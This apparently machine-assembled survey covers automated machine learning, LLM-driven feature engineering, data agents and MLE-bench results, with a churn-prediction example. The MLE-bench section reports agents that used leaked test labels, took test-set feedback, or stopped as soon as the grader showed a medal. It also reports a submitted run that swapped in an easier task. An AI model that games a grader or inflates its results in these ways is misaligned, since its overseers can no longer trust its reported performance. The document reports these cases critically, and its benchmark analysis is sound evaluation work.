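| B | 9 July | 10 |

With a cut-off of 30 June, the software produces these features:

| Customer | Number of orders | Total spent | Average order | Days since last order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 36 | 12 | 25 |
| B | 1 | 10 | 10 | 79 |

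The July order does not count towards B's figures. Including it would be target leakage, because the company wants to predict in June whether B will come back.

"Deep" refers to stacking one operation on another. Suppose each order consists of several items, listed in a third table with three numeric columns. Five operations (sum, average, maximum, minimum and standard deviation) turn these into 15 new columns for each order. If the orders table already has four numeric columns, each order now has 19, and applying the five operations again gives 95 features per customer. One of them is the average price of the most expensive item in each of a customer's orders, which an analyst might not have thought to try.

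The algorithm's developers tested it in three data competitions with nearly 1,000 participants in total. It beat most of the contestants in two and reached 94% of the best score in the third. Dissanayake and colleagues compared three feature tools and found Featuretools suited to linked tables. Autofeat and PyCaret were not designed for such data, and Autofeat was also slower.

The algorithm uses the links between tables but has no information about what the numbers mean. If the company records refunds as positive amounts, or some orders in yen and others in Hong Kong dollars, the algorithm will add them up and produce a total that looks reasonable but is wrong.

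Automated feature generation also produces many useless columns, which feature selection removes. Suppose 60 of the 95 features have nothing to do with cancelling. A statistical test at the usual 5% level would still keep about three of them by chance. Two common alternatives judge the features together. Lasso fits a linear model with a penalty that pushes the weights of weak features to exactly zero, and recursive elimination repeatedly trains a model and drops the feature it relied on least. PyCaret offers both, whereas Featuretools users need a separate program. Cross-validation has to repeat the selection within each round, because selecting features using all 1,000 customers lets those in the held-out group influence the model.

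### Features proposed by language models

A language model can use the names and descriptions of the columns, which deep feature synthesis ignores. For example, it might suggest dividing the monthly price by the number of days a customer listened, because people tend to cancel services they pay for but hardly use.

CAAFE (2023) was the first well-known tool to work this way. It gives a language model a description of the dataset, the meaning of each column and the quantity to predict. The model writes Python code for a new feature, and CAAFE runs the code and checks by cross-validation whether the feature helps. It then sends the result back to the model and prompts it for another feature. According to *From Stochastic Answers to Verifiable Reasoning* (2026), CAAFE raised the average ROC-AUC on 14 tables from 0.79 to 0.82.

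Later systems mostly changed the feedback the language model receives. OCTree trains a decision tree and puts its rules into the prompt, so the model can use the columns and thresholds that mattered. LLM-FE treats the task as a search over programs and builds on the best ones so far. *Tabular Feature Discovery With Reasoning Type Exploration* (2025) introduced a system that switches between styles of reasoning and favours those that have produced useful features.

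These systems had each used different datasets, language models and prediction models, so nobody could tell which ideas worked. *LATTEArena* (Hao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) broke 15 of them into components and rebuilt them as 24 configurations to compare on equal terms. It measured the gain on the validation data that guided the search, on separate test data, and on the test data with AutoGluon as the prediction model. The average gains in accuracy on classification tables were as follows.

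| Where they measured the gain | Range across the language-model methods (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Validation data, random forest | 2.04 to 3.55 |
| Test data, random forest | -0.06 to 0.86 |
| Test data, AutoGluon | -0.73 to 0.13 |

Most of the apparent gain disappeared on new data, because the search had kept whatever happened to suit a small validation set. With AutoGluon, more than half of the methods made the predictions worse. Autofeat, which uses no language model, gained 0.31 points with AutoGluon, more than any of those methods. On regression tables, the gains with AutoGluon were also close to zero or negative.

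Elaborate search did not help much. The most complex methods used about ten times as many tokens (the units of text for which language-model providers charge) as simple prompting. When Hao and colleagues gave simple prompting the same budget as the best of the expensive methods, it did better. Most of the language-model methods did run in about a tenth of the time Autofeat took.

The main weakness of this comparison is that its default language model was GPT-4o, from 2024, and current models write much better code. However, *SymboLLM-FE* (2026) also reports small differences. In one group of its comparisons, CAAFE, OCTree, LLM-FE and a new method all score within about a point and a half of each other on each classification table. A stronger language model also cannot add information that the table lacks. In the KKBox study by Han and colleagues, the clearest improvement for customers who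 renew by hand came from adding the listening logs, a new source of data.

Practical use has lagged behind the research. *How Usable is Automated Feature Engineering for Tabular Data?* (2025) rated CAAFE unusable because its reliance on a language model made it too expensive. It also noted that CAAFE could not run locally and had no documentation. Language model prices have fallen since, so cost is probably less of a problem now.

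### Finding, joining and understanding the sources

All these tools assume that someone has already found the right data, linked it and understood it. In a company, this is often the hardest part. Ma, Shankar and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?*, interviewed six firms in different industries that were building agents to answer questions from company data. Four problems came up repeatedly:

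- One question may need data from several databases that use different query languages.
- The same customer or product may have a different identifier in each one, such as bid_123 in one table and bref_123 in another.
- Some facts exist only in free text, for example a publication date in the middle of a sentence.
- Some questions require knowledge that is not in the data. Volatility of a share price, for instance, has to be calculated from prices adjusted for splits and dividends.

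Ma and colleagues then built a test, the Data Agent Benchmark, with 104 questions over 17 datasets. They started with clean public data and damaged it in the ways the firms had described. The best agent, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 running in its Codex software, answered 57% of the questions correctly on a single attempt, given a description of every database and hints about the damage. Every agent failed on the patents dataset because its dates were written in many different ways and the agents' search patterns never covered them all.

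The agents usually found the right tables and columns. A separate language model classified the wrong answers by cause and attributed 57% to faulty code, 31% to a faulty plan and 11% to using the wrong data. A human reviewer fully agreed with it on only two thirds of a sample, but the order of the causes was the same in the reviewer's classification. In one error, an agent's search for "MALE" also matched "FEMALE", which mislabelled patients' sex.

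On a dataset of US government spending, agents that received the hints spent many steps cleaning a damaged identifier before joining the tables. Agents without the hints never discovered the damage, finished sooner and returned a wrong answer. No error message appeared, so only someone who knew the data would have suspected a problem.

*DataSpace* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) introduced a larger test, which the KDD Cup, an annual data mining contest, used in 2026. Each of its 410 tasks consists of a question and a folder of files, typically about 20, which can include tables, databases, long PDFs and videos. The agent must return a complete table, and one missing row makes the answer wrong. With a fixed set of tools, the best of six models, Grok 4.5, solved 66.3% of the tasks, and 76 tasks were solved by none of the six. Every model was less accurate on tasks that required joining tables,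 by 9.7 to 19.8 points. In more than half of its failures, Grok found the right result but returned a wrong table, often with a column too many or too few. These failures are partly due to strict marking, and a person could fix many of the tables in a minute.

Only three of the 136 Grok failures examined came from choosing the wrong source. But finding the right file among 20 is much easier than searching a whole company's data. Search is a serious obstacle in KramaBench, which has 104 questions over about 1,700 real files. *OGDA* (Zhang, Tsang and colleagues, 2026) reported that agents filled up their working memory by opening files and then lost track of what they had found. In its remedy, one agent maps the files beforehand, recording which columns in different files mean the same thing, and another checks each entry against the data. The agent that answers questions may open only files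 that it has first looked up on the map. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, this raised the average score from 56.4 for a plain agent to 73.0, the highest in the comparison. With GPT-6 Luna, the score rose only from 44.1 to 53.0.

Voting among several attempts does not fully solve the problem. Li, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *A Design Space for Data Agents*, examined the program that won the KDD Cup. The program had a language model vote repeatedly on which tables to use, and usually kept only a small fraction of them. In 5 of the 33 tasks they could check, it left out a table that a reference solution used. In two of those tasks, the table got no votes in five rounds.

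Building a data system that runs every night is even harder. *DAComp* (Lei, Meng and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 210 tasks, including the design of multi-stage database programs that turn raw company records into tables ready for analysis. The agents succeeded at fewer than 20% of these engineering tasks.

| Benchmark | Task | Best result | When the researchers tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| KramaBench | Answer questions from about 1,700 files | 73.0 (average score out of 100) | November 2026 |
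| DataSpace | Return a complete table from about 20 mixed files | 66.3% | July 2026 |
| Data Agent Benchmark | Answer questions across several damaged databases | 57% | Spring 2026 |
| DAComp, engineering part | Build multi-stage database programs | Under 20% | By early 2026 |

The scores are not comparable with each other, and models have improved since most of these tests. Each question in the first three benchmarks has one correct answer, so a program can mark it. The music company's training table could not be marked this way, because whether a free trial counts as an order, or a family account as one customer or four, depends on how the company works and what it wants to predict.

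### Putting the model into service

After training, an AutoML system can save the model together with its preparation steps, so that a new customer's missing age is filled in the same way as in training. A scheduled job can load the saved file for the nightly scoring. For uses that need an immediate answer, a small web service keeps the model in memory and returns a prediction whenever another program sends a customer's data. Cloud platforms set up this service, called an endpoint, without the user writing any code.

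The most accurate ensembles can be too slow to use once deployed. AutoGluon can therefore replace the several cross-validated copies of each model with one copy trained on all the data. This makes predictions several times faster, usually with a small loss of accuracy.

Supplying the features is harder. The model needs the same columns every night, including "days since last order", but the orders are stored in a payment system that isn't connected to it. A data engineer has to write a job that recalculates the column using the same definition as in training. If the training data counted days from the date of payment but the nightly job counts from the start of the subscription, every value will be slightly off and the software will raise no error. Saving the feature definitions with the model, as Featuretools allows, reduces this risk but doesn't connect the payment system.

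### Drift and retraining

A common measure of drift is the population stability index, or PSI, which comes from credit scoring. It compares the distribution of a feature in the training data with its distribution now:

$$\text{PSI} = \sum_i (a_i - e_i)\,\ln\frac{a_i}{e_i}$$

Here $e_i$ is the share of customers in group $i$ at training time and $a_i$ is the share now. Suppose half of the music company's customers had automatic renewal when it trained the model, and now only 30% do. The shares have gone from 50/50 to 30/70, and the calculation is

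$$(0.3 - 0.5)\ln\frac{0.3}{0.5} + (0.7 - 0.5)\ln\frac{0.7}{0.5} \approx 0.102 + 0.067 = 0.169$$

or about 0.17. By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 needs no action, a value between 0.1 and 0.25 deserves attention, and anything higher calls for an investigation or a new model.

The rule is crude, partly because small samples produce high values by chance. With $k$ groups and samples of $n$ and $m$ customers, PSI averages roughly $(k-1)(1/n + 1/m)$ even when nothing has changed. If the company divides a feature into ten groups and compares its 1,000 training customers with 100 new ones, the average is 9 × 0.011, or about 0.10, and many features would set off an alert without any real change.

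PSI also measures changes in the customers, not in the accuracy of the model. If a rival launches a cheaper service, the same kinds of customer may start leaving at twice the rate while every feature keeps its old distribution. PSI then stays near zero even though the model underestimates how many will leave. If an advertising campaign brings in many students, PSI may jump while the predictions remain good. Accuracy can be checked reliably by comparing predictions with what customers did, which takes at least 30 days under KKBox's definition of churn.

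AutoML simplifies retraining more than any other part of operations, since the software can repeat the whole search on newer data without supervision. With a tabular foundation model, the company only has to replace the old labelled customer records with recent ones. A cautious company would then run the new model alongside the old one, compare them on the latest customers and keep the old one in case it has to switch back.

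Using the model changes the data it will later learn from. If the support desk calls the 500 customers most likely to cancel and persuades 100 of them to stay, the next training table will list these 100 as customers who stayed, and the new model will learn that customers like them are unlikely to cancel. The usual remedy is to leave a small random group of high-risk customers uncalled and see whether they cancel. The company loses some subscribers this way, so a manager has to agree to it.

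### What the cloud services cover

Google's developer training page *Automated Machine Learning (AutoML)* lists the tasks that people usually associate with AutoML: building and selecting features, choosing the algorithm and its settings, and evaluating the results. The list omits deployment and monitoring, although Google sells both on the same platform.

The large providers have gradually absorbed AutoML into broader products. Google moved its separate AutoML services for images, text and tables into Vertex AI, its general machine learning platform. In September 2024 it stopped letting customers train AutoML text models there and directed them to its Gemini language models. In late 2023 Amazon moved the graphical interface of its AutoML service, SageMaker Autopilot, into SageMaker Canvas, a tool for people who do not write code. Programmers could still call Autopilot directly. Microsoft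 kept AutoML as a feature of Azure Machine Learning but announced that support for the first version of its programming library would end in June 2026, so companies with older scripts had to rewrite them.

By 2025 all three let users deploy a finished model to an endpoint and offered monitoring as a separate function. Customers had to set up the monitoring, choose the thresholds and decide how to respond to alerts. Azure's drift measures include the population stability index (PSI).

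*A Multivocal Literature Review on the Benefits and Limitations of Industry-Leading AutoML* (Quaranta, Azevedo and colleagues, 2025) covers 54 academic sources and 108 others, such as technical blogs, about the AutoML tools of Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft. It found that the tools clearly helped with data preparation, feature building and tuning, but covered the whole process unevenly and still required skilled users. Its sources date from 2017 to 2022, before the current generation of language models, which have changed how people write code more than who is responsible for a running system.

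*Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022) shows what that responsibility involves, drawing on interviews by Shreya Shankar and three colleagues with 18 machine learning engineers at companies working on products such as chatbots, self-driving vehicles and financial services. Some of the engineers retrained their models every hour and others every few months, and none described a scientific method for choosing the interval. They kept older or simpler models ready as a fallback, added hand-written rules to block predictions they knew were wrong, and took turns being on call. Many alerts were false alarms, so the engineers learned to ignore some of them, while real faults were often one-off problems that no existing check covered. An AutoML system can supply a new model when such a fault occurs, but an engineer first has to find out whether the old model caused it or something else did, such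 as a supplier changing a file format.

### Coverage by stage

The following table rates how far current AutoML systems cover each stage of the pipeline, leaving aside agents that write the pipeline themselves.

| Stage | Rating | What the software does | What people still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framing the question | Manual | Nothing | Define "cancelled", the lead time and the measure of success |
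| Finding and joining sources | Manual | Nothing, in most systems | Locate the data, match identifiers, learn what each column means |
| Cleaning | Partly automated | Drops constant columns, flags some oddities | Decide which values are wrong and why others are missing |
| Column types, gaps and encoding | Automated | Handles all three by default | Correct a misread column |
| Building features | Partly automated | Summarises linked tables, tries combinations | Declare links and cut-off dates, add knowledge of the business |
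| Selecting features | Automated | Removes weak columns | Veto columns the company may not use |
| Choosing, tuning and combining models | Automated | Runs the whole search, or avoids it with a foundation model | Set a time limit |
| Evaluation | Partly automated | Calculates scores on held-out data | Choose the right split, judge whether the score is good enough |
| Deployment | Partly automated | Packages and hosts the model | Supply fresh features, connect the model to the support desk |
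| Monitoring | Partly automated | Calculates drift measures, sends alerts | Set thresholds, find the cause |
| Retraining | Partly automated | Repeats the search on new data | Choose the timing, approve the new model, keep the labels trustworthy |

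## Language-model agents that write the whole pipeline

An AutoML system chooses among steps that its developers programmed in advance. A pipeline-writing agent is a language model that writes the program itself, so it can attempt any stage of the pipeline that can be done in code, including the joining and cleaning that AutoML systems mostly leave to people. In October 2024, the best such agent did well enough to win a medal in 17% of the past data competitions it was tested on. By November 2026 the figure was above 70%, though leaked answers and uneven rules inflated some of the scores between those dates.

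### How an agent searches for a pipeline

AIDE, an open-source agent from the company Weco, set the pattern for most later ones. Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, describe it as a search over complete Python scripts. If the music company gave AIDE its customer data, the search would run like this:

1. The agent receives a description of the task, the data files and the measure of success, such as ROC-AUC.
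2. The language model drafts several scripts, each with a plan of a few sentences. Every script does the whole job: it loads the data, builds features, trains a model, scores it by five-fold cross-validation and writes a file of predictions.
3. The software runs the scripts and records each one's score or error message.
4. If a script crashed, the language model receives the error message and writes a short diagnosis and a repaired version.
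5. Otherwise, the agent takes the script with the best score and prompts the language model for exactly one change, such as a new feature or a different learning rate.
6. The agent adds a summary of the attempt to later prompts and goes back to step 3. When time runs out, it hands in the script with the best score.

Each script descends from an earlier one, so the attempts form a tree. The first seven might look like this (the scores are invented):

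| Script | Origin | Content | Cross-validated score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Draft | Simple linear model on the profiles | 0.74 |
| 2 | Draft | Boosted trees on all columns | 0.82 |
| 3 | Draft | Neural network on the listening logs | Crashed |
| 4 | Repair of 3 | The same network, using less memory | 0.79 |
| 5 | Change to 2 | Adds the trend in listening | 0.83 |
| 6 | Change to 5 | Lower learning rate, more trees | 0.84 |
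| 7 | Change to 6 | Adds the city code | 0.83 |

AIDE continues from script 6 because its search is greedy, meaning it always works on the best script so far. It would not return to script 4, even if two more changes would have put the neural network ahead. Real searches are much longer. *MLEvolve* (2026), a later agent, allows up to 500 attempts in 12 hours and works on three branches at once.

### Agents, AutoML systems and combinations of the two

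Agents differ from AutoML mainly in the range of solutions they can try. *Pro² Agent* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) points out that people have to define an AutoML system's options beforehand, so it cannot readily introduce a new algorithm or change a whole training procedure. AutoGluon needs a finished table with one row per customer, whereas an agent could write the code that joins KKBox's 30 gigabytes of listening logs to the payments, try several ways of summarising the logs, or train a network on the raw daily sequences.

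This freedom makes mistakes more likely. AutoGluon's developers had to guard against memorised answers only once for all users, but an agent writes new code for each task and has to get such details right every time. Suppose one of its scripts calculates a target encoding from all 1,000 customers before cross-validation. The score will be too high, so a search that keeps the highest score will tend to select scripts with this kind of error over correct ones.

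Developers have added safeguards against data leakage. The agent MLE-STAR checks its own code for leakage, according to *ScienceFlow* (2026). Chen and colleagues' system keeps the validation answers outside the agent's workspace and uses a separate program to score the predictions.

Agents also use far more computing time than they need. Phani, Strauss and Schelter (2026) explain in *stratum* that an agent may run thousands of pipelines that overlap heavily, and that some of them run out of memory. Their prototype combines a batch of pipelines into one plan before running them, which made searches up to 16.6 times as fast.

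The two approaches are easy to combine, because an agent that writes Python can call AutoGluon or a tabular foundation model in a few lines. The library then chooses and combines the models, while the agent uses its attempts to join tables and build features. Many successful Kaggle contestants in 2024 divided the work with AutoGluon in much the same way.

*AutoKaggle* (2024) is an early relative of such hybrids. Its five agents (a reader, a planner, a developer, a reviewer and a summariser) work through a competition in fixed phases, test their code as they go and can call a library of machine learning tools. In its developers' evaluation, it did better than the average human contestant. However, even with a good library, the agent's own work may not add anything, as Hao and colleagues found for features that language models proposed.

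### MLE-bench

The standard test for these agents is OpenAI's *MLE-bench*. Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) started with 5,673 finished Kaggle competitions, excluded those organised by ordinary users, and screened the remaining 586 by hand to select 75. The tasks cover images, text, sound and tables. They estimated that an experienced engineer would need less than two hours for 22 of them, two to ten hours for 38 and more than ten for the other 15, not counting model training time. The 22 easiest tasks form a light version that costs much less to run.

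Kaggle often keeps the answers to its test data secret. In those cases Chan and colleagues made a new test set out of the public training data, usually a tenth of it. The agent gets the description and the remaining data, works alone for up to 24 hours on a machine with one graphics processor, and hands in a file of predictions. It may not look up solutions online or fill in predictions from its own knowledge. A program then marks the file and compares the score with the contest's final human leaderboard, using Kaggle's rules for medals:

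| Teams in the contest | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 | Top 40% | Top 20% | Top 10% |
| 100 to 249 | Top 40% | Top 20% | Top 10 teams |
| 250 to 999 | Top 100 teams | Top 50 teams | Top 10 teams, plus 0.2% of all teams |
| 1,000 or more | Top 10% | Top 5% | Top 10 teams, plus 0.2% of all teams |

The usual measure is the medal rate, the percentage of attempts that earn any medal. It is demanding, since only nine people had won medals in more than 75 different Kaggle competitions when the benchmark appeared.

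In October 2024 the best combination of agent and model was AIDE with OpenAI's o1-preview, which won a medal in 16.9% of attempts. The software around the model mattered as much as the model. With GPT-4o, AIDE reached 8.7%, while two general-purpose agents reached 4.4% and 0.8%. Those two often stopped early, sometimes after a few minutes, despite instructions to use the whole day. All three agents started jobs that overloaded the machine and rarely considered how long their code would take to run.

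Extra attempts helped more than extra time. With one attempt per contest, o1-preview won medals in 16.9% of contests. With eight, it won at least one medal in 34.1%. Raising GPT-4o's time limit from 24 hours to 100 increased its share of contests with a medal only from 8.7% to 11.8%. A second graphics processor made little difference, and in the logs that Chan and colleagues read, the agent never tried to use it.

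These scores are not entirely comparable with human ones. Some of the contests took place a decade before the test, so an agent can use methods that the contestants did not have, but the contestants usually had weeks or months to work on their entries.

### What made the agents better

Toledo and colleagues investigated which part of an agent limits its performance. They separated the search policy, which decides which script to work on next, from the operators, the prompted steps that produce a new script (draft, debug, improve). They tested three search policies on the light version of MLE-bench, mainly with the language model DeepSeek-R1. One was greedy search, which AIDE uses. Another was evolutionary search, which keeps a fixed number of scripts, picks the better ones more often as parents, changes one or merges two of them, and drops the worst.

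Monte Carlo tree search starts at the root of the tree and at each fork follows the branch with the highest value of

$$Q(v) + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(u)}{N(v)}}$$

Here $Q(v)$ is the average score of the scripts in branch $v$, $N(v)$ is the number of attempts in that branch, and $N(u)$ is the number of attempts from the fork as a whole. The constant $c$ sets how strongly the formula favours branches with few attempts. The scores are rescaled so that the best script found scores 1 and the worst scores 0.

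Suppose the search has made nine attempts, eight in a boosted-tree branch with an average score of 0.9 and one in a neural-network branch with a score of 0.6. If $c$ is 0.25, the trees get 0.9 + 0.13 = 1.03 and the networks get 0.6 + 0.37 = 0.97, so the search stays with the trees. If $c$ is 0.75, the trees get 1.29 and the networks get 1.71, so the search tries the networks again.

With AIDE's original operators, the choice of policy hardly mattered. Medal rates differed only slightly between values of $c$ from 0 to 0.75, and evolutionary search was no better. Toledo and colleagues then rewrote the operators in three ways:

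- AIDE put a summary of all earlier attempts into each prompt. The new version showed the language model only the other attempts made from the same script, so that it would propose something different from them.
- The prompts asked for simple solutions at first and for more advanced ones after several attempts.
- The prompts encouraged the model to reason at length before it wrote code, which roughly doubled the amount of text it produced.

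With greedy search, the new operators raised the medal rate from 39.6% to 45.5%. Switching to Monte Carlo tree search added about two points, for a best result of 47.7%, so most of the gain came from better prompts. A change in test setup made an even larger difference. AIDE with o1-preview scored 35.2% in OpenAI's tests and 45.9% when Toledo and colleagues ran it in their own software on a faster graphics processor.

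*FML-bench* (2026), which compared six agents on 18 machine learning research tasks, also found that a simple greedy agent came close to the best tree-search agent, and that both did much better than the other four. Greedy search did well on tasks where many different changes helped, and broader search did well where few did. An agent that started greedily and widened its search once progress stalled beat all six.

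The search also overfits. Over 24 hours, the score AIDE calculated for its own scripts kept rising, while its results on the test data levelled off and even fell slightly. If the agents had picked their final script by its test score, the medal rate would have been 9 to 13 points higher. Toledo and colleagues recovered most of that gap by letting an agent submit its three best scripts and counting the best result. A company can't do that, because it learns which model was best only after using it. But it can hide a set of customers from the agent until the end, like the 250 that the music company set aside, and then compare a few finalists on them.

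A stronger language model does not always help an old agent. *MARS* (2026) reran the AIDE agent with newer models on what appear to be the 15 hardest tasks. AIDE won medals in 15.6% of attempts with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 17.8% with Gemini 3 Pro, and almost half of the Gemini 3 Pro attempts did not produce a valid file. The MARS agent plans around its time budget, splits its code into modules and compares past attempts to draw lessons from them. It won medals in 37.8% of attempts on these tasks with Gemini 3 Pro.

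Pro² Agent, from Chen and colleagues at Google and Johns Hopkins University, relies less on trial and error. Before writing a solution, it runs small diagnostic scripts on the data, lists what is likely to limit performance, and searches the literature for remedies. Each remedy gets a confidence between 0 and 1. The agent then tests the remedies one at a time, starting with the highest score, which is the confidence divided by one plus the number of earlier attempts at the same problem. For example, a remedy with a confidence of 0.8 for a problem that the agent has already tackled twice scores 0.8 / 3, or 0.27, so the agent first tries a remedy with a confidence of 0.5 for an untouched problem, which scores 0.5. If a change brings the expected gain, the agent keeps it and raises the confidence. Otherwise, it undoes the change and lowers the confidence.

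On the light version, Pro² Agent's first complete solution, before any revision, earned a medal in 57.6% of attempts. The rate was 28.8% for MARS's first solution and 12.1% for that of a plain coding loop with the same language models as Pro² Agent. After five scored solutions, Pro² Agent's medal rate was 66.7% and MARS's was 39.4%. MARS typically tries more than 70 versions of its code for each task, so the newer agent seems to gain more from analyzing the problem first than MARS gains from a long search.

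### The scores and their flaws

The next table shows how much scores on all 75 tasks have risen, based on a selection of agents that does not always include the best one at each date.

| Date | Agent | Language model | Time limit | Medal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | AIDE | o1-preview | 24 hours | 16.9% |
| June 2025 | ML-Master | DeepSeek-R1 | 12 hours | 29.3% |
| September 2025 | R&D-Agent | GPT-5 | 12 hours | 35.1% |
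| December 2025 | ML-Master 2.0 | DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 24 hours | 56.4% |
| February 2026 | MLEvolve | Gemini 3 Pro | 12 hours | 61.3% |
| November 2026 | Pro² Agent | Gemini 3.5 Flash, supervised by Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24 hours | 70.7% |
| November 2026 | Pro² Agent | The same | 48 hours | 76.0% |

The table leaves out the highest score, 77.8% as of February 2026, which belonged to an agent called Disarray. Disarray combined four language models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The benchmark's maintainers marked its entry as using leaked test labels. The best entry without that mark had a score of 61.3% as of mid-February.

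The leaks come from faults in the benchmark itself. The maintainers list 11 of the 75 tasks as faulty, including 5 of the 22 in the light version. In four of the faulty tasks, the files given to the agent reveal the answers. One of these is Random Acts of Pizza, a contest to predict whether a request for a free pizza on Reddit will succeed. The data include a column for the giver's username, which identifies someone only if the request succeeded. This is target leakage, and a model that uses the column can make perfect predictions. The other three tasks concern gestures on video, the position of smartphones and images of kidney tissue.

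In three more tasks, the best human score is barely better than the median, so a tiny difference decides who gets a medal. The rest have errors in how the benchmark prepares the data, such as not properly separating the speakers in a speech task's test set from those in its training set. The maintainers postponed the repairs to a second version of the benchmark because fixing the tasks would have invalidated the existing scores.

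The four leaking tasks are among 75, so they can account for at most 5.3 points of Disarray's lead, which was more than 16 points. Its developers also reported that the agent received feedback from the test set while it worked, and the maintainers moved it to a separate list. When Toledo and colleagues let their agents use test scores throughout the search, the medal rate rose by 9 to 17 points. Disarray's developers have not published its code, so nobody else can work out how much each advantage contributed.

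Other entries were also hard to compare because time limits ranged from 12 to 36 hours, and hardware ranged from one older graphics processor to two much faster ones. KAPSO, an agent with a medal rate of 50.7%, stayed on the main list even though it stopped each run as soon as the grading program reported a medal.

Some agents search the web while they work or use a library of advice drawn from past competitions. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Assembling Insights for Agentic Machine Learning Engineering Systems*, warn that a web search can find the winning solution to the contest the agent is being tested on. Excluding that contest by name does not remove the risk, because related contests can share code. One of the top teams in the second round of the AI Mathematical Olympiad reused code from the winner of the first round.

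The maintainers stopped accepting new entries on 24 April 2026, and the leaderboard was still closed in October, when Jin and colleagues wrote that the pause was meant to make results fair and comparable. Since the closure, teams have published their scores elsewhere. In May the GitHub user warlockee (2026), in *Add Orze MLE-bench Lite results (90.91%, #1 on Lite)*, posted a single run in which the agent Orze won medals in 20 of 22 tasks. The run replaced a contest about taxi fares, for which the grader had awarded no medal, with an easy one about a fictional spaceship that is not in the official light version. On the official list Orze's result would be 19 of 22, or 86.4%.

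Chen and colleagues leave out agents that used test feedback. The best earlier agent in their comparison, AIBuildAI-2, ran on Claude Opus 4.7 and also scored 70.7%. Pro² Agent matched that score in one run over the 75 tasks, with a lighter model doing all the coding. In the 48-hour run, Pro² Agent produced a valid file for every task, beat the median human on 84% of them and won 57 medals, 19 of them gold. MARS+, a version of MARS with more hardware, had won gold more often (33.8% against 25.3%). Progress in 2026 therefore came mostly from tasks on which earlier agents had won no medals.

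Medal counts are a rough measure. In its own tests, *MLE-World* (2026) found that one easy task supplied 17 of 31 gold medals and that nine tasks never produced a medal. AIDE won gold twice as often as another agent (11.8% against 5.9%), but the other agent submitted valid files more often and finished 10.4 percentile points higher on average. A company would probably prefer the other agent, because getting a usable model every time matters more to it than occasionally getting a winning one.

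### Contests with answers that agents cannot have seen

All 75 contests ended before the benchmark appeared, and the winners often published their solutions. A language model may have been trained on these solutions, even if its developers block web access during the test. Entering agents in contests that are still running is one way to avoid this problem.

*CoMind* (2025) describes an agent that reads what other contestants post on a competition's forum, as human contestants do. The agent performed at medal level in real competitions. The paper also presents a version of the test for past contests, in which the agent sees only discussions and code that were public before the deadline. The result is encouraging but dates from mid-2025, and the agent depends on human contestants to post good ideas.

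*KompeteAI* (2025) submitted agents' predictions for the contests in MLE-bench's light version to Kaggle, which marks them against the original hidden answers. All the comparable agents won medals less often on Kaggle than on MLE-bench. The test used one run per agent and models from 2024 and 2025. The results suggest that MLE-bench's new test sets are somewhat easier than the real ones, or at least different enough to favour the agents.

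Part of an agent's advantage from past contests is legitimate, since experts learn from them too. Jin and colleagues tested this by choosing 12 contests as targets and collecting advice from 148 others, none of which could have borrowed from a target. The advice came from winning notebooks and the winners' written explanations. It more than doubled an agent's average score, on a scale that makes results comparable across contests, and improved the result on all 12 targets. In a contest about forecasting energy use, every run with the advice beat the best run without it, even though none of the related contests involved energy. GPT-6.1-Sol, the strongest language model in the test, also benefited.

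### Training language models

Agents have further to go in research work, which is less tidy than a Kaggle contest that comes with a dataset, a target and a measure of success. In PostTrainBench, an agent must take a language model that has only learned to predict text and train it further to do well on tests of mathematics, coding, medical conversation and other skills. The agent has to find the training data and choose the method itself. In the results that Chen and colleagues list, Claude Fable 5 did best, with an average score of 41.8, up from 28.6 for Claude Opus 4.7 in the same software. GPT-5.6 scored 36.2. The models that the agents had to train scored 51.1 when their own developers did the further training.

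## Decisions that still call for expert design

Every search for a good model, whether by random search or by a pipeline-writing agent, improves a score that someone chose beforehand. In the formula behind Auto-WEKA, the search varies the algorithm and its settings, while the customer table and the loss stay fixed. An agent can also join files and build features, but it still ranks its scripts by the measure in the task description. Before the search begins, experts still need to decide what to predict, which data to use, which measure to optimize and which constraints to apply.

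Software can fall short on these decisions for different reasons, and better models remove only some of them. It may lack skill, as when an agent writes faulty code for reading a medical scan, and better software could fix that. It may also lack information because the deciding fact is in no file it can open. The music company's records, for instance, don't show how a customer would have reacted to a discount that nobody offered. Finally, some decisions require a person to answer to a regulator, a court or a patient, even if the software decides well.

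### Who will leave, and whom a discount would keep

So far the music company's target has been whether a customer leaves. Suppose the support desk now has 500 discounts to give away. The customers most likely to leave seem the obvious recipients, but some of them will go whatever the company offers. *Data-Driven Prescriptive Analytics Applications* (2024), a survey, sorts customers into four groups by how they respond to such a campaign. With invented figures, the groups might look like this:

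| Group | Chance of leaving without a discount | Chance of leaving with one | Customers kept per 100 discounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost causes | 90% | 90% | 0 |
| Persuadables | 40% | 15% | 25 |
| Do-not-disturbs | 30% | 45% | -15 |
| Sure things | 3% | 3% | 0 |

Do-not-disturbs leave more often after the offer, perhaps because it reminds them of a subscription they hardly use. A very accurate churn model would put the lost causes at the top of its list, where 500 discounts would keep nobody. The same discounts would keep 125 customers if they went to persuadables. Tuning the model for a higher ROC-AUC does not help, because it still ranks customers by their risk of leaving rather than by how much a discount would reduce that risk.

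The desk needs to know the uplift, the difference that a discount makes for a customer with features $x$:

$$u(x) = P(\text{leaves} \mid x, \text{no discount}) - P(\text{leaves} \mid x, \text{discount})$$

Each customer either received a discount or didn't, so no row of the table records what that customer would have done in the other case. The company has to compare similar customers, and the comparison is reliable only if chance decided who got the offer. If staff used to give discounts to customers who called to complain, the discounted customers probably left more often than the others, and a program could wrongly estimate that discounts cause customers to leave.

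Eva Ascarza of Harvard Business School ran two field studies of customer retention offers, which the American Marketing Association summarised in *Eva Ascarza Receives 2023 Weitz-Winer-O'Dell Award for Retention Futility* (2023). A membership organisation in North America added a gift to some of its renewal letters, and a mobile phone company in the Middle East texted some customers an offer of extra credit. In Ascarza's method, a company first tries the offer on a random sample, fits a model of who responds, and uses it to choose among the remaining customers. Choosing customers by their predicted response to the offer rather than their risk of leaving lowered churn by 4.1 to 8.7 percentage points. In some cases, contacting the customers most likely to leave increased churn.

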